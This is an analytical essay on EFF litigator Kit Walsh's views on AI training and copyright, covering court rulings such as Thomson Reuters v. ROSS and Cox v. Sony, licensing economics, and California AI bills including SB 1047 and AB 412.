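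On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and had advertised itself as a competitor at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

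Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes how the court dealt with ROSS's defenses. ROSS said that training was a new purpose because its users never saw a headnote. The court replied that training was only a step towards a research service like Westlaw, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also cited *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle*, but the court limited those cases to copying needed to reach functional parts of software. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions, but had used headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Market harm counted against ROSS because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. The court added that good faith, if it still matters, also counted against ROSS, whose staff had tried to access Westlaw under false pretences.

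The ruling weakens the first step of Walsh's argument, her defense of copying as a stage in making new, noninfringing images. ROSS lost even though what it showed its users was also noninfringing. The court read *Sega* much as the Copyright Alliance had urged against EFF in 2023. Writing for the same group, Madigan (2026) states his conclusion in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

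A developer's legal risk depends on whose work it copied. ROSS used one company's product to build a replacement for it. An image generator trained on Getty's catalogue is fairly similar, because it can supply pictures to Getty's customers. A general language model used for programming, translation and homework has much less in common with any one novel. The Third Circuit also noted that ROSS's system was not generative.

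The decision binds federal trial courts in only a few places, including Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Authors Alliance, a group that favors wide access to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways.

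The same court had been more favorable to fair use in April, when it found that UpCodes, a website of building codes, had made a transformative use of copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought the decision might help AI developers but would be hard to apply to them. On November 5, Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the law on training as unsettled.

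### Cox v. Sony and liability for what users do

A 2026 Supreme Court decision strongly supports Walsh's view that a user who steers a model towards a copy should be liable, not the toolmaker. Record labels had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Court held that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. An AI developer can now argue that the same rule applies when users ask for pictures of Batman.

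*Cox* does not protect a developer from claims about its own copying, which include every claim about training. It also leaves open who makes the copy when a model produces one. Cox only carried files that its customers chose to share, while an image generator supplies the picture, sometimes to a user who did not want a copy. A company that encourages infringement can still be liable. Orrick let the artists pursue such a claim against Stability AI in 2024, partly because of the chief executive's remark about recreating images. After *Cox*, the artists will have to show more than that the company knew what some users would do.

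In the Mosaic brief, EFF tries to use *Cox* against market dilution as well. It argues that courts should judge a toolmaker's responsibility for its users under secondary liability, not fair use. That stretches the decision too far, because Cox had not copied the labels' songs to build its network. The Court therefore had no reason to consider how a service's effects bear on the copying used to build it.

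### Characters and song lyrics

Walsh predicted that the owner of a reproduced training image would have the strongest case against an image generator. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on similar grounds in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints show generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, Shrek and Superman beside the originals, the kind of evidence she found missing from the artists' and Getty's complaints. The studios allege direct as well as secondary infringement, so *Cox* would not end their suits. Midjourney relies on fair use, and no court appears to have tested Walsh's prediction in a final judgment.

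The studios' claims are also broader than the one she described, because they concern characters rather than particular training images. This is another reason to think her estimate of "a handful" of owners is too low.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over the training of Claude on song lyrics and the lyrics it produces. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at one hearing the judge seemed open to the idea that training on lyrics is fair use, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too. At another hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". Her main concern, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, was that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute.

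## Her case against new copyright controls and broad AI rules

Whatever the courts decide about fair use, Congress could require developers to get permission before they train on copyrighted work. Walsh thinks that would leave most artists worse off. In the October 2023 filing she signed, EFF told the Copyright Office that developers could not feasibly ask every owner, because copyright covers every amateur photo and forum post from the moment someone makes it. EFF argued that only companies that owned an archive or could afford to license one would then be able to train a model. It expected higher costs, worse service and a narrower range of expression.

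The filing says little about what those companies would do to artists. EFF had covered this in *AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market*, a companion post to Walsh's essay that is best read as the organization's view. A small number of companies commission millions of works a year. If they needed a training right, they could demand it in their standard contracts, and an artist who needed the work would sign. Game companies were already making voice actors start each session by recording a waiver. Getty's largest single expense is the fees it pays creators, so it would have a strong incentive to train a model to replace those creators. EFF concedes that a permission rule might protect wages for a while, because the tools would disappear or get worse.

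If developers had to pay one dollar for each of five billion images, the bill would be $5 billion. A giant technology company might pay that, but a university lab could not. An illustrator who made 300 of the images would get $300, if her contract let her keep it.

EFF assumes in its forecast that companies can take the right from artists, and its post doesn't cover payments that artists cannot sign away. EU law already gives authors and performers a right to such payments for rentals of films and recordings. A similar rule for training could prevent companies from taking the payment through contracts, although someone would still have to find and pay millions of copyright owners.

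### Where the licensing money has gone

EFF still makes this argument. In *Copyright Kills Competition*, Noble (2026) compares giving artists new rights to giving a bullied child more lunch money. Noble's evidence comes from music streaming. Google reportedly paid one label more than $400 million, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% stake, but she says labels frequently fail to share such payments and artists rarely benefit from the equity. Her account is a little too bleak, since Sony and Warner did share some of the proceeds when they sold Spotify stock in 2018.

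The evidence from AI deals is mixed. *Lost in Compression* (Malevé, 2024) contrasts Stability AI, which took images directly, with Getty, which used its dominant market position to acquire rights by contract and trained an image generator on its own collection. Getty's approach is close to what EFF predicted, except that it happened without a new law. Shutterstock, another large photo agency, announced a "Contributor Fund" in 2022 to pay artists whose work had trained OpenAI's software, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023). It is unclear how much individual artists have received.

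Book authors have sometimes done better. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors of certain nonfiction titles an optional three-year AI license at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. Authors usually keep their copyright and license it to a publisher, so they have something to bargain with. Artists who draw for game companies usually don't own that work. EFF's forecast therefore looks right for artists who sign away all their rights, but too pessimistic for authors who keep their copyright. The *Bartz* settlement is weak evidence about either group because it compensated authors for piracy.

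Some evidence also supports the claim about competition. ROSS, the startup that Thomson Reuters sued, went out of business before the appeals court ruled. Noble cites studies finding that researchers do more text and data mining in countries that protect it from copyright claims. But computing costs also keep small companies from training large models, so free access to data would not by itself create a competitive market.

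Websites might impose licensing without any change in copyright law. In June 2026 Noble objected to proposed internet standards that would let sites identify each automated visitor and block any that hadn't paid. She accepts that AI crawlers can overload sites and that AI may cost publishers readers, but thinks these barriers would also shut out archivists and researchers.

### Displaced artists and the quality of AI work

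On EFF's podcast in 2024, Walsh said it was understandable that artists turn to copyright when AI threatens their income. But she objected that people have used copyright to censor journalists, artists and libraries, and that its penalties can ruin an ordinary person. She likened artists' loss of work to other cases of automation, in which the machines' owners get the gains and displaced workers have to find another income or go hungry. The filing similarly calls for "broader and more flexible tools than copyright law", but does not specify them.

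Many artists think AI differs from other automation because developers built it from the artists' own work. Ortiz (2023), a concept artist and one of the plaintiffs suing Stability AI, asked the Senate for laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and use artists' work only if the artists opt in. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) argues that developers steal artists' labor by taking the product of years of work without consent or payment, then selling a substitute for the artists' future work. It separates this argument from the questions of whether AI pictures are art and whether entering one in a competition is cheating.

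Walsh's legal argument doesn't address this complaint, which would stand even if no output resembled any training image. Her better answer is to share the gains from automation by supporting everyone who loses work to it. That would help a displaced translator as well as an illustrator, whether or not a developer had used their work. But no such support exists on the scale she has in mind, so for now an artist who accepts her argument gives up a possible payment and gets nothing in return.

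The filing also played down how much work artists would lose, predicting losses at "the low end of some creative labor markets". It said there were reasons to believe that current generative AI systems were "limited by their very nature to a relatively low quality of output", because reproducing common patterns leads to rehashed themes. On the podcast, Walsh said that AI could replace stock photography but the higher end of the market was safe.

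Later results count against that claim. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects, including product design and video animation. The best agent matched or beat the human professional on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same index at its high-effort setting. The filing did say "current" technologies, and the index does not measure whether AI breaks new artistic ground. Still, a limit inherent in the technology should not have shrunk this much in three years.

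Her prediction about stock images was better. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg and Lam studied a platform with nearly 500 million images and videos. After generative AI arrived, the number of images for sale rose steeply, while the number made by humans fell dramatically. But buyers chose AI images over human-made ones, which suggests that the AI images weren't low quality, even at this end of the market. The fall in human-made images makes the lack of an alternative to copyright more serious, though it doesn't make copyright a better remedy.

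Walsh suggested collective bargaining, which she called artists' best tool but "really not a good enough tool at this point". EFF's companion post praised a Writers Guild of America proposal to bar AI from counting as a writer or supplying source material. After a long strike in 2023, the Guild won a contract with both protections. The contract didn't settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

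Most illustrators can't bargain together as the Guild did, because they are freelancers and US antitrust law can treat joint demands by independent contractors as price-fixing. In *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won't protect creators*, Doctorow argues that a new labor law might help where copyright would not. He has long worked with EFF, so his agreement with Walsh is not independent support, but his proposal is more specific than anything in the filing.

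### Consent, style, likeness and labels

The Copyright Office asked whether copyright owners should have to opt in to AI training or be able to opt out. EFF rejected both, saying "There is no opting out of fair use". EFF saw no need for new copyright legislation while courts were still applying the existing law, and warned that a hasty restriction could last for an author's life plus 70 years.

EFF also opposed any protection against AI imitating an artist's style. Copyright already prevents many mostly original works, such as unauthorized sequels, and EFF thought a ban on imitating something as elusive as style would suppress far more. Walsh said on the podcast that she should be free to draw eyes the way an artist she admires does, but a rule that covered only AI would still let her. EFF's objection to such a rule has to be that people also express themselves through AI, which is a reasonable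 but weaker argument.

EFF would accept a federal right of publicity, which gives people control over uses of their name, likeness or voice, only if it were narrow and replaced broader state laws. EFF supports protection against false endorsements, but it cites cases where the right has gone too far, including the talk show host Johnny Carson's successful claim against a company selling "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. However, a right limited to endorsements would not help a voice actor whose employer puts a clone of her voice in a game, since no player would think she was endorsing anything. A broader right might not help her either if she had to waive it to get the job.

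EFF was more open to labels on AI material, as long as they didn't burden small developers or let anyone track anonymous speakers. Her colleague Jacob Hoffman-Andrews objected on the podcast that people spreading disinformation would simply strip out a hidden watermark.

### Openness and the limits of licenses

Walsh explained her views on regulation most fully at a panel on October 13, 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The transcript, Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, often swaps her name with that of Kat Walsh, the general counsel of Creative Commons. This section attributes remarks to Kit, the litigator, based on their content.

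When another panelist suggested that software had gone unregulated, Walsh pointed to export controls and Section 1201. She said the First Amendment protects software but doesn't forbid all regulation of AI. The government has to weigh its reasons for a rule and look for less restrictive options before banning people from sharing code. She considered privacy an equally fundamental right that can justify limits.

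She thought licenses were useful for telling people what they may safely do, but poor at preventing misuse. When people asked why she didn't forbid fascists to use her creative work, she replied that fascists would be giving the work a completely new message, which would probably be fair use, so the license couldn't stop them. Others would ignore the license because they already intended to break the law. A data owner could impose stricter terms by contract, but that wouldn't settle the privacy rights of the people in the data.

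She gave the example of pictures of herself that she had put on Flickr under an open license, without agreeing that police could use them to train facial recognition. On the podcast she said that her ideal AI would use data "sourced in a consensual way", again with privacy in mind. So Walsh would give the person in a photograph a say over some training, but not the photographer through copyright. This is consistent because the two have different interests, but it may not satisfy an artist who cares mainly about consent.

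At the end of the panel, Kit Walsh endorsed Kat Walsh's warning about rules that only the most powerful companies can meet, and compared such rules to early controls on the printing press, which let authorities decide who could spread ideas. Similarly, EFF says in its filing that open models promote competition because more people can understand and adapt them. It adds that marketing a model as open does not make it open.

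### Government and workplace decisions

Walsh wants much stricter limits on AI that makes decisions about people. At the panel she called police facial recognition "just harmful". She objects to predictive policing, and to algorithms that help decide who stays in jail before trial, because, she says, the right data don't exist. She said on the podcast that a tool that really predicted crime would send police to Wall Street. Police records show how officers have treated people, not who committed crimes, so better technology can't fix the problem.

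She also wants to end secrecy about the software that governments use. Some forensic software estimates whether a defendant's DNA is part of a mixture found on a weapon. Vendors claimed that their code was a trade secret, and at first some courts let them withhold it. Walsh said this began to change in 2021, when defendants argued that the right to confront evidence includes the right to inspect the software. Inspection of a tool used by New York City's chief medical examiner uncovered a hidden function that might have led to people being wrongly jailed. On the podcast, she complained that agencies buy such systems the way they buy printers, although the software in effect makes policy and may keep applying an old rule after the legislature has changed it.

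Walsh doubts that human review is enough, because reviewers tend to trust the machine or use it as cover for their own bias. Her concern is relevant to California's SB 947, which the legislature passed in 2026. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the bill would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and would require a person to corroborate the system's output if they relied on it primarily. The bill targets a harmful use, as Walsh recommends, but a manager who routinely agreed with the machine might still comply.

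### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), says that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" can distort factual information. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), mentions a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

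The next month, Walsh and Noble called the order a "blatant attempt to censor" language models. They argued that it would make models less accurate by pushing companies to undo their work to reduce bias. In one set of AI-generated images, for instance, more than 90% of the judges were men, although 34% of real judges are women. They accepted that the government may buy services that reflect its views, but said it may not use contracts to influence what the public can get.

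The evidence of bias is good, but they don't discuss how clumsy corrections can introduce new errors. The order also covers only federal purchases, so it affects the public only if companies change their ordinary products to win contracts. Later events make the worry about wider pressure more credible. *Trump's Federal Trade Commission Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, quotes a report on a proposed policy from the commission, which enforces consumer protection law well beyond government contracts. EPIC also sees the policy as an attempt to undermine state regulation of AI.

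### SB 1047 and AB 412

EFF has applied similar ideas to two California bills, although staff other than Walsh signed the letters. SB 1047 would have made developers of the most powerful models assess and guard against catastrophic risks, and would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In a March 2024 letter signed by Hayley Tsukayama, EFF (2024) took a "support if amended" position. It wanted lawmakers to drop most of the bill but keep CalCompute, as a check on a market that only large companies can afford to enter.

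The letter called risk assessment good practice but objected to criminal penalties for developers whose predictions proved wrong. It said the bill left terms such as "unsafe behavior" undefined, which would favor companies with the most money for compliance. It also argued that focusing on catastrophic risks distracted from present harms. Lawmakers later removed the criminal penalties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and starts planning for CalCompute.

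AB 412, a California copyright bill, would have required developers to document the covered works they trained on and help copyright owners find out whether their own were among them (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). EFF (2026), in a letter signed by Rindala Alajaji, called this impossible because the Copyright Office has no reliable way to search for works in bulk, and one registration may cover a whole group of photographs with little detail about each. The bill exempted universities and governments, but not independent developers who adapt existing models. EFF added that copyright owners already had ways to enforce their rights, having filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies.

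The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 16 in May 2025, but a Senate committee held it on August 13, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, which ended its chances for the session. EFF was right that developers can't identify the owner of everything they copy, but they can usually say which websites and datasets they used. The EU already requires a public summary of training content. A similar rule would give Ortiz part of what she asked for without making every developer investigate ownership.

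### Powerful open models

SB 1047 also raised a problem that regulating uses, as Walsh prefers, doesn't handle well. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and repair its safeguards. Once it releases the parameters, anyone can copy them, train away the safeguards and run the model in private, and the company cannot recall it. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law against the weapon might not deter that person, and any punishment would come after the attack. Many safety researchers therefore want developers to test for such abilities before release and withhold the parameters if the tests find any.

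In its letter on SB 1047, EFF gave a partial answer, borrowed from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, so a model can't refuse to write one without refusing a lot of harmless work. This is a good argument about email, but it is much weaker for detailed instructions on making a pathogen, where the text itself is dangerous.

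Defenders of open models also argue that outside researchers can study the models, that small companies can build on them, and that withholding one does little good if a similar model is already available. These are reasons to set a high threshold for restrictions and to ask how much danger a particular release would add, but they don't show that every model is safe to release.

Walsh does not appear to have answered the safety case directly. Her account of the First Amendment would allow a narrow limit on release if nothing less restrictive would work. She also accepts that the terms of use in a license won't stop someone determined to do harm, which makes the problem harder. The uses she most wants to restrict involve police forces, government agencies, employers and landlords. A court can identify these and order them to stop, but someone running a downloaded model in secret is much harder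 to find.
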